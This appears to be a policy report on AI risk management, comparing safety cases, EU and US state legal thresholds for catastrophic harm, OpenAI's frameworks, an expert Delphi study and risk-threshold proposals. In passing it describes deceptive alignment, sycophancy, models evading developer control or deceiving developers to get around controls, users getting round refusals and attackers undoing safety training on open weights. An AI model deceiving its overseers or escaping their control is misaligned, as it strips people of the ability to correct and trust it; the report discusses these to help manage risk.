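| Rely on organisational culture only for less capable systems | More capable systems have a greater need of a safe organisation |

The most serious of these objections is that the argument linking test results to safety claims is missing. Suppose a model fails to write a working exploit in a test. To conclude that it poses no new risk of cyberattack, the developer also has to argue that the testers drew out its full ability, that real attackers will not have better tools, and that later updates will not change the result. Any of these claims could be false even if the test result is correct.

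The objection to risk cases is weaker. In the AI proposal, a risk case is an argument that a system is dangerous, which reviewers compare with the developer's argument that it is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend something very similar, a "counter-case", because people who write safety cases tend to look for evidence that supports their conclusions. They also use "defeaters", specific doubts that the writers must either answer or accept as residual risks. The safety engineers therefore disagree among themselves about how to build doubt into a case.

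Some AI safety researchers dislike safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2025 that they have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they distort people's thinking, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence and reporting risks. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case consists of evidence about risk, collected throughout development. In their view, Greenblatt has described "paper safety", an old problem in which a safety case is used merely to rubber-stamp a decision.

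### A worked case

To show what they want, Feakins and colleagues sketched a case in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a claim into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. The top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it are two dangers. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals but pursues others. The other is a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each danger, the case has to show what the developer did during development, at deployment and afterwards. The evidence comes from published research, so the sketch illustrates the method and does not show that any particular model is safe.

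They also use the weapons danger to show how residual risk arises. The model learned about weapons from its training data, which is too large for developers to clean completely. The developer then trains the model on people's judgements of its answers to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Some requests still get through, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner may then accept, as a residual risk, that training on people's judgements has made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

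That last step leaves out the risk that remains from the original hazard, which is that someone still gets help with a weapon. Sycophancy is a new hazard that one of the safeguards created. The risk owner has to accept or reduce both risks, so the bank would need a separate entry for each in its risk register.

In their sketch, Feakins and colleagues also call weapons capabilities a hazardous event, but a capability is not an event and would fit better under their definition of a hazard. If safety specialists find it hard to place a capability in their own scheme, carelessness can't be the only reason AI researchers have the same difficulty.

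Feakins and colleagues note a further problem with very large harms. If a model could end civilisation, the severity could look infinite, and so would the risk at any probability above zero. They respond with the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a risk owner stop when the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. But someone still has to estimate the improvement, which is difficult if the value at stake is infinite.

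### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, made the most political objection in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They accuse AI companies and AI safety groups of "safety revisionism", meaning the replacement of established terms and methods with vague ones. They argue that this lets the companies decide how much risk the public should bear.

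Their argument draws on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should calculate risks and let society decide what level is tolerable. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people.

Engineers can turn such a limit into a target for a particular safeguard. Khlaaf and Myers West give the usual scale of safety integrity levels.

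| Safety integrity level | How often the safeguard may fail when needed | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

Suppose the bank expects its assistant to attempt five harmful commands a year and will tolerate one getting through every hundred years. It has to reduce the risk by a factor of 500, so it needs a level 2 safeguard that misses no more than one harmful command in 500.

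Khlaaf and Myers West find no comparable figures in developers' promises that their models will not cause "large-scale catastrophe". They also object to a version of Google DeepMind's framework that based the target for a model's robustness on a safety case. Engineers set the target through a risk analysis, then use the safety case to show whether the system meets it. A company that derives the target from its own safety case could choose a target it already knows it can meet. Google DeepMind's 2026 definition of a safety case is closer to the engineers' usage, although the company still decides what is acceptable.

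Starr's work also distinguishes individual risk, the yearly chance that a given person dies, from societal risk, the chance of a single event that kills many people. Capability thresholds mostly deal with societal risk. An AI product with a million users that killed one in 10,000 of them each year would cause 100 deaths a year. That rate would be at Starr's limit for nuclear power, but no single accident would come near a threshold of thousands of deaths.

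Khlaaf acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could quantify the failures of AI models as engineers do for control systems, so developers could fairly ask how they are supposed to meet the demand for numbers. Under the engineers' approach, a supplier who can't show that a system meets the target doesn't get approval for critical uses, whereas developers' policies let the company proceed on its own experts' judgement. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about who should bear the burden of proof while the failures can't be measured.

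Khlaaf and Myers West fear that loose language will weaken military standards in particular. An officer responsible for managing risk may read "safety case" in a supplier's documents, assume that the supplier has done the traditional work, and approve a system with only a "veneer of safety". They cite Task Force Lima, a US Defense Department group that assessed generative AI by evaluating its capabilities instead of using established safety practices. The example shows a military body choosing what they consider the weaker method, but it doesn't show that confusion about words led to the choice. Speed and enthusiasm for the technology could explain it equally well.

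### Models without a single use

Developers reply that a general-purpose model has no single intended use, which is a strong answer to much of this criticism. Bloomfield and Rushby largely accept it. They divide safety engineering into eight steps, and the first five (describing the surroundings, stating requirements, finding hazards, setting safety requirements and checking that these cover the hazards) depend on knowing where the system will operate. They say that for a general-purpose model, the companies that build products with it have to do those steps.

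Khlaaf's answer is to assess each intended use. This works for the bank, but not fully for the developer, who has to decide whether to release the model before knowing all its uses. A capability threshold at least gives the developer something to test at that stage. Assessing intended uses also does little about thieves, who will ignore a stolen model's operational design domain.

As a compromise, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that developers choose representative uses, put each one through the full process, and work out which general claims about the model would help the companies that build on it. This would show whether the developer's tests provide the evidence a customer needs, though it would not reveal everything. Bloomfield and Rushby also criticise governments and developers for considering mainly the worst cases, because minor faults can become intolerable at scale. If one answer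 in a million is harmful, a model that gives a billion answers a day produces a thousand harmful ones daily.

A second reply is that engineering methods don't fit some AI safety research. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue for the Safety Conception, under which the field includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They reject the Engineering Conception because it would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent systems would have reasons to seek power, as well as proposals to license developers according to the computing power they use. They add that traditional engineering has no equivalent of harm from autonomous AI agents.

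This reply refutes the claim that all AI safety research must be engineering, but Khlaaf's argument doesn't depend on that claim. She describes what it takes to show that a system is safe, whereas Harding and Kirk-Giannini are deciding which research belongs in the field of AI safety. Alignment research can belong to the field because it aims to reduce harm, even though an aligned model can still be unsafe when a particular bank uses it.

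Harding and Kirk-Giannini also side with the engineers in rejecting what they call the Catastrophic Conception, which limits AI safety to disasters caused by future systems. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from, so separating the two problems by severity hides their common cause. They accept that preventing catastrophe might deserve priority, but want researchers to show this in each case rather than assume it.

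### What new names would settle

Some of these objections would disappear if AI researchers chose different words. For example, "red teaming" means different things in cybersecurity and in AI. Khlaaf suggests calling the AI version boundary testing or stress testing, which would not change the testers' work. The split between safety and security is also mostly a matter of words, as long as each organisation uses one rule to separate the two and assigns responsibility for every kind of event.

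The objection to "safety case" is only partly about wording. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that people can use the same notation for other purposes if they call the result an assurance case, and Feakins and colleagues say that evidence gathered only at release should go by another name. A more modest name would keep a military buyer from expecting too much, but the developer would still lack an argument linking test results to claims, and records of decisions it never wrote down during training.

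The objection about alignment mainly concerns method rather than the definition. A developer could satisfy Khlaaf's vocabulary by renaming its safety team "alignment", but that would not identify any new hazards. Someone would still have to ask who could be hurt when the model did exactly what its users wanted, and the answer would differ between a bank and a hospital.

Engineers and AI researchers could agree on what "severe" and "acceptable" mean and on how to measure risk, but still disagree about where to set a risk threshold, because someone must also decide how many deaths are too many. Starr would have left that decision to elected governments.

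## How laws and companies put numbers on severe harm, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union and three American states wrote definitions of serious AI harm into law. Only the American definitions specify numbers of casualties and dollar amounts. OpenAI, which has to comply with both European and American laws, uses two definitions whose casualty thresholds differ by a factor of about forty or more.

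### The EU's definitions and its test for residual risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following: a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. One death is therefore enough, as it is for a safety engineer, and so is unlawful discrimination, even if it injures nobody.

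The Act uses a separate term, systemic risk, only for general-purpose models. It means a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of such models, which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable damage to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that build on the model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, so a developer and a regulator could both read it correctly and still disagree about whether a particular risk is systemic.

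Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Once it applies, the supplier will have to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It will then have to reduce them until it can judge both the residual risk from each hazard and the system's overall residual risk acceptable. Suppose a system has ten hazards, each with a one in 1,000 chance per year of seriously injuring someone. Each risk might be acceptable alone, but the supplier would also have to judge whether the combined chance of about one in 100 per year is acceptable.

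The supplier must first try to design risks out, then control those that remain, and then inform and train its customers. Guide 51 sets out much the same order. But Article 9 sets no acceptable level of risk, and it covers only risks that the supplier can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. If a bank bought a credit-scoring system and employed too few people to check the system's decisions, the bank would have to deal with the extra risk itself. The bank's coding assistant is probably not a high-risk system, in which case Article 9 would not apply to it.

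### One definition in three states

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. It followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the casualty threshold as 50 or more people, but the statutory threshold is more than 50.

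The amount of harm is only part of the definition, because the model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

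California's law excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in very similar form, and from lawful activity by the federal government. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially to the harm. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the definition does not cover models trained with less computation, regardless of how many people they harm.

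New York's legislature started with different numbers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage to rights in money or property. The harm did not have to come from a single incident. The definition covered weapons and unsupervised conduct by a model, and its list of crimes was open-ended, so it could have included arson, which California's list omits. Harm inflicted by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it. That person's conduct also had to be a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and one the developer could reasonably have prevented or limited.

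Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk". This lowered New York's casualty threshold from 100 to just over 50, a change the law firm attributes to alignment with California rather than a new estimate of the danger.

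The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also uses California's amounts, causes and exclusions. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Another Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, had used New York's original threshold of 100 people.

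### Two definitions at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work addresses many smaller harms.

OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, serves as its published framework under California's law and as its public summary under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI acknowledges that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. A customer who reads that OpenAI has dealt with the risk of "severe harm"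 therefore needs to know which document the statement comes from.

| Definition | Deaths or injuries | Money | Single event or accumulated harm | Required cause | Excluded harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU serious incident | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | Serious harm to property, with no figure | Each incident separately | An incident or malfunction of an AI system | None by name |
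| EU systemic risk | No figure | No figure | Either | High-impact capabilities of general-purpose models | Risks not specific to those capabilities |
| California, amended New York, Illinois | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Single incident | Weapons help, unsupervised cyberattack or listed crime, or evading control | Public information, lawful federal activity, harm without a material contribution from the model |
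| New York as passed | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion in money or property rights | No single-incident rule | Weapons, or unsupervised conduct that would be a crime | Harm by another person, unless it meets the three conditions |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | Not stated | For tracked capabilities, a plausible route that frontier AI makes possible | For tracked capabilities, harm already possible with older tools, or slow enough to remedy |
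| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property | Single incident | Cyberattack, weapons, manipulation or loss of control | None by name |

### Sixty deaths and 400 million dollars

In a hypothetical case, an unsupervised AI agent running on a frontier model breaks into a hospital group's computers. Equipment fails, 60 patients die, and the property damage comes to $400 million.

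| Definition | Does the attack qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU serious incident | Yes | One death would have been enough |
| EU systemic risk | Unclear | It depends on the impact on the EU market and whether the danger could spread at scale |
| California, amended New York, Illinois | Yes | 60 is more than 50, although the damage is under $1 billion |
| New York as passed | No | Both figures are too low |
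| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | No | Both figures are far too low |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | 60 is more than 50 |

The state laws define a risk rather than an event, so the attack counts under them only if someone could have foreseen a material risk of it. Article 9 concerns the risk that a supplier accepts in its own high-risk system, so it would not classify the attack.

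Small changes to the story would change which definitions the attack meets. If it had also seriously injured 40 people, it would have met New York's original definition. If it had killed 45 people and done $900 million of damage, it would have fallen just short of both of California's thresholds, and the law doesn't combine deaths and damage.

California's definition depends on how the harm is caused as well as how large it is. Suppose a criminal had directed the attack and used the model only to write the exploits. The deaths and damage would be the same, but the model would not have acted without human oversight, so the attack would fall outside the definition unless the model had also evaded someone's control. This is odd, because the legislature's findings in SB 53 list AI-enabled hacking among the dangers and mention malicious use. Developers' cyber thresholds, by contrast, mostly cover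 people using models this way.

The states have a lower threshold for reporting. A "critical safety incident" includes a loss of control over a frontier model that causes a single death or bodily injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers must report such incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

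### What 272 experts meant by catastrophic

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing each other's anonymous ones. The study ran from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. They considered 24 kinds of risk from MIT's AI Risk Repository. Each expert rated severity only for the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

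For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that the risk might cause by late 2030. The research group MIT FutureTech published the full scale, which covers ten areas of harm.

| Level | People | Financial loss | Unequal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No injuries, or minor ones | Under $10,000 | None, or noticeable bias |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination |
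| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Systemic oppression worldwide |

The hospital attack is "substantial" by its deaths and "severe" by its cost, and the higher level counts, so it is rated severe. Its cost therefore raises its rating on this scale, whereas it qualifies in California because of its deaths. California's thresholds equate 50 people with $1 billion, or $20 million a person. The bottom of the "severe" level equates about 100 deaths with $100 million, or $1 million a death. The attack did about $6.7 million of damage for each death, which lies between the two. Any threshold set in both people and money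 implies such a ratio, though nobody proposed these ratios as the value of a life.

The labels do not match either. California can call a harm catastrophic at 51 deaths, which is "substantial" on this scale. Harm that OpenAI calls severe is also "severe" on this scale if it kills thousands of people, but "catastrophic" if it costs hundreds of billions of dollars.

On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030 at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming organisations and governments took no new measures against them. The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity, along with the experts' estimates of what would happen if everyone took pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

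| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm, no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The order of these five means little because their average severity ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5. With pragmatic measures, environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent) also stayed above 10 per cent, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5 per cent.

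These figures would be much more alarming if "catastrophic" meant only mass death. A loss of $100 billion or a worldwide loss of privacy also qualified, and the results don't show which outcome each expert had in mind. The percentages can't be added together, because one catastrophe could belong to several categories. Saeri and colleagues describe them as a summary of beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies, and note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Some participants nominated themselves, and these volunteers may be unusually worried about AI risk.

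After a pilot, Saeri and colleagues also raised the start of the catastrophic level from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a $50 billion loss has no level. They admit that harms listed at the same level in different columns may not be equally bad, and that small changes to the descriptions could move a risk across the 10 per cent line. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design, but the researchers say it did not influence the results.

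### What a bank would miss

A bank that took its definition of severe harm from the state laws would leave out discrimination. The Dutch benefits scandal, for example, involved no weapon, unsupervised crime or escape from control. The EU's definition of a serious incident would probably cover a similar case. On the Delphi scale, systemic discrimination can rate as low as "minor", the same level as injuries without deaths.

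Small losses also go uncounted if the law considers each incident separately. If thieves used AI to commit 100,000 separate frauds of $15,000 each, the total would be $1.5 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. New York's original wording made it easier to add up such losses, although the bank would still have had to show a qualifying cause. The same total would be easier to count if one faulty update took it from all the accounts overnight, because that looks more like a single incident.

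These measures also leave out whether the bank itself would survive. A $300 million outage could put a small bank out of business, yet it is below every dollar threshold in the laws and in OpenAI's documents, and fines and lost customers may not count as property damage at all. The Delphi scale would rate the outage as severe, but it would give the same rating to an equal loss at a global bank that could easily absorb it. An enterprise therefore needs at least one measure of severity that relates a loss to its own size, alongside measures of harm to other people.

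### Narrow or wide

Supporters of a narrow definition can argue that these laws were never meant to cover everything. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception, while the RAISE Act has a different target. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. With a short list of causes, a developer also knows what to test for, and the shared wording helps it use one framework in several states. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

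The main argument against defining severe harm with numbers is that the definition also determines what developers look for. OpenAI left persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework because it did not fit the criteria for severe harm. thezvi was unconvinced and pointed out that the framework's first version had a Critical threshold for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The harm from such a model might build up over many conversations, without any single disaster that could be counted. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does list harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, but the company calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

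A narrow definition is reasonable for a law that requires a few large developers to assess and report risks, provided that other laws cover the remaining harms. It is a poor general meaning for "severe", because most of the damage an ordinary firm could do with AI would fall below its cut-offs. These cut-offs may also be hard to correct. California's Department of Technology must review each year which models and developers the law should cover, but the definitions it has to review do not include catastrophic risk.

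## Rewriting developer policies in risk-management terms, 2024 to 2026

A threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion covers only the severity of a risk. Engineers also want its probability, and neither the state laws nor OpenAI's definition of severe harm sets an acceptable yearly probability for such a loss. Starting in 2024, several groups of researchers tried to fill this gap by rewriting developers' policies in the risk-management terms of older industries.

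### From a tolerable risk to a capability threshold

Aviation and nuclear power already have numerical limits on acceptable risk. Under American aviation guidance, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For each plant, Britain's nuclear regulator considers a member of the public's annual risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call such limits risk thresholds. When they wrote, no AI developer appeared to have a clear one.

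They use Guide 51's definition of risk and exclude a company's own losses, such as fines. They also distinguish risk thresholds from two other kinds of threshold already in use.

| Threshold | What it measures | Weakness | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Calculations used to train a model | A very imperfect proxy for risk | Picking out models for closer scrutiny |
| Capability | What a model can do | Leaves out attackers' numbers and society's defences | Triggering extra safeguards |
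| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | The estimates are unreliable | Helping to set capability thresholds, and informing decisions |

Koessler and colleagues recommend that a regulator or company first set a risk threshold. Analysts would then build a risk model, which traces the paths from an AI model's capabilities to harm, and use it to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed that threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold.

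In a hypothetical example, a government decides that AI-assisted attacks on payment systems costing more than $500 million should happen no more than once in 100 years on average. Analysts estimate that 20 criminal groups a year will attempt one with a new model's help, that none could write the necessary exploit without it, and that defenders will stop 95 per cent of attacks that use a working exploit. If the model supplied an exploit every time, one attack a year would succeed (20 × 0.05). To stay within the government's limit, the model could supply an exploit in no more than 1 per cent of attempts, which is therefore the capability threshold for a model without safeguards.

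A more capable model can still meet the limit if its safeguards are good enough. If the model could write the exploit in half of all attempts, for example, the safeguards would have to stop 98 per cent of those successes.

The result depends heavily on the number of attackers, which nobody can measure in advance. The capability threshold falls to 0.1 per cent if there are 200 groups instead of 20, and rises to 10 per cent if there are two. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, and expect developers to rely mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates improve.

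They argue that a limit set in advance stops a company from deciding that the risk is acceptable once it has seen the estimate. They also acknowledge that it gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Both points are right, but the second limits the first, because a company that can't move the limit can still lower its estimate by assuming two criminal groups instead of twenty. Someone outside the company would therefore have to check the assumptions as well as the arithmetic.

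A stronger argument for risk thresholds is that they express different dangers in the same units. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons may accept far more risk from one than from the other without noticing. It can compare the two risks if it expresses both in expected deaths or dollar losses. Koessler and colleagues note that risk estimates would allow this comparison even without a threshold.

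They observed that developers at the time mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and seldom how likely this was. That can make a capability threshold too strict, for instance if few attackers have access to the model, or too lax if there are more attackers than the developer imagined.

### Pairing a measure of risk with a measure of safeguards

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) built a complete management process around similar reasoning in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Most of them worked at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management. They call the limit a risk tolerance and turn it into pairs of measurable thresholds, one for a key risk indicator and one for a key control indicator. The first is a proxy for risk, such as a model's score on hacking tasks. The second is a proxy for how well the safeguards work, such as the share of attacks they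 stop.

Each level of the risk indicator has a minimum level of the control indicator that keeps the risk within the tolerance. The payment example gives these pairs, each of which allows one severe attack in 100 years.

| Risk indicator: attempts in which the model could write a working exploit | Control indicator: share of those successes that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 5% | 80% |
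| 20% | 95% |
| 50% | 98% |

Any two of the three quantities (tolerance, risk indicator and control indicator) determine the third. For example, if a developer's best safeguards stop only 90 per cent of attempts, it can't release a model that would otherwise succeed in more than 10 per cent of them. Campos and colleagues think developers are usually in this position with the most serious risks, because few safeguards exist and developers can mainly vary capability. A developer that can't reach the required control level has to pause development.

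Campos and colleagues give an example, which they label fictional, in which a model scoring 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, needs security level 3 to keep the risk of economic damage below 1 per cent a year. They describe the damages as "below $500M", but presumably meant above. A more serious weakness is the pairing of this score with a security level. Security levels describe how hard it is to steal a model's weights, so a high level would not stop a criminal who signs up as an ordinary customer. A developer needs a control indicator for each path to the harm. Campos and colleagues provide for this elsewhere, with separate indicators for containment (protection against theft or escape) and for deployment (such as how many times a month users get round the model's refusals).

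Campos and colleagues also want indicators for what they call assurance processes, methods that could give positive evidence that a model with dangerous capabilities won't cause harm. Safety engineers would recognise the aim, but they use "assurance" for evidence about any system, including a harmless one. According to Campos and colleagues, nobody had demonstrated a process offering strong guarantees for large language models by early 2025.

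Risk indicators can also describe the outside world, such as a rise in criminals' use of language models. A developer that tracked this use could update the figure of 20 groups. Such indicators partly answer the complaint that capability thresholds are based only on the model.

Campos and colleagues also propose a risk register that a bank's risk officer could read easily. Each entry has a named owner, an inherent risk level before mitigation, a residual level afterwards, the paired indicators and an action plan. But the levels refer to the developer's riskiest model, so the bank can't copy them into its own register and would still have to assess its coding assistant in its own setting.

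The framework is less clear about whose tolerance it refers to. The main text defines risk tolerance as the total risk from AI systems that society will accept, but the glossary definition refers to "society or AI developers". If five developers each allow themselves a 1 per cent yearly chance of the same disaster, and their risks are independent, the public faces a yearly chance of nearly 5 per cent. Whoever sets a tolerance therefore has to specify whether it applies to one model, one company or the whole industry. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set it, as they do in aviation, but they ask developers to publish their own in the meantime.

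The framework acknowledges that current methods can't rigorously show that a given pair of thresholds keeps risk within the tolerance. It specifies which numbers a developer should look for, but most of them don't exist yet.

### Environment, threat source and capability together

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a framework that treats deployment context and capability as equally important. Assessors analyse three factors together.

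- The deployment environment is the setting and its constraints, including the field of use, the users, the regulations and the available oversight.
- The threat source is whatever could trigger the harm, which may be a criminal, human error or the model's own misalignment.
- The enabling capability is the ability that makes the harm possible.

These definitions appear in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Concordia AI wrote with the developer Z.AI for models whose weights anyone can download. It is a companion to version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework and uses the same two kinds of limit. A red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safety measures. Assessors then place the model in a green, yellow or red zone. The developer can release a green-zone model freely and a yellow-zone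 model with restrictions, but cannot release a red-zone model.

The Shanghai laboratory tested models against these lines in seven areas of risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that no model crossed the yellow lines for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research, and calls the risks in those areas manageable "under current deployment conditions". That qualification is useful because it limits the finding to those conditions. The tests also came before Mythos and Astra, so they provide little evidence about the models a bank might buy in late 2026. The updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds 17 harder cyber scenarios.

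Publishing a model's weights shows why the three factors belong together. Suppose a model in the payment example could write a working exploit in 5 per cent of attempts. When people can use it only through the developer's own service, 20 groups try, safeguards stop 90 per cent of the successes, and a severe attack succeeds once in 200 years. If the developer publishes the weights, perhaps 200 groups try and all of them remove the safeguards. A severe attack then succeeds once every two years, so the risk is a hundred times higher even though the model's capability hasn't changed.

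Tse and colleagues conclude that capability thresholds for such models may need to be lower, and they add a fourth factor, societal resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Resilience determines how much risk from the other three factors a society can absorb. To bring the published model back within the limit of one severe attack in 100 years, defenders would have to stop 999 of every 1,000 attacks that use a working exploit, up from 950. Guide 51 similarly considers, on a smaller scale, whether people can avoid or limit the harm.

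The framework has no formula for combining the four factors. Tse and colleagues prefer an overall judgement to a separate test for each factor. This suits the poor quality of the data, but two assessors could agree about every factor and still put a model in different zones.

The meaning of "capability" also shifts within the document. Tse and colleagues define enabling capability as what a model can do without additional safeguards. They apply this definition to open-weight models, for which they want testers to measure the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights by training them further. But they allow developers of closed models to measure the deployed system, with refusals and monitoring in place. The capability score would then already reflect the safeguards, and an assessor could easily deduct their effect again when calculating residual risk. The score would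 also not be comparable with an open-weight model's score.

Residual risk is harder to estimate once a model's weights are public. Attackers can undo safety training with a few harmful examples, and methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge often fail after a little further training. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to report the wider uncertainty along with the estimate. For instance, a developer might report one severe attack every 200 years for the closed service, but a range from one every two years to one every 50 years for the published weights.

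They find that removing dangerous material from the data before training holds up much better, because attackers can't reactivate what a model never learned. This filtering is close to what Guide 51 calls inherently safe design, so assessors could again disagree about whether it lowers the inherent risk or only the residual risk.

Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. Vetted security partners tested the model before wider access and the release of its weights. GLM-5.3 is Z.AI's model and the company's staff helped write the framework, so this is a company's account of its own conduct.

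### Acceptance in the EU's code of practice

The European Union brought some of this vocabulary into regulation with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers can sign it to show they comply with the AI Act's rules on models with systemic risk. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria.

As summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Measure 4.1 of the Code requires developers to set "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk", one for each systemic risk they identify. Developers must base these on evidence, including model evaluations, risk modelling and monitoring after release, and explain how they use the thresholds to decide whether to accept a risk.

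The Code adds risk acceptance to the developers' vocabulary as a separate step with its own criteria. Under OpenAI's framework, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" a risk, which leaves the acceptable level open. Under the Code, the threshold must be measurable, but the developer still proposes it. Two companies could therefore accept different levels of the same risk, provided each explained its choice.

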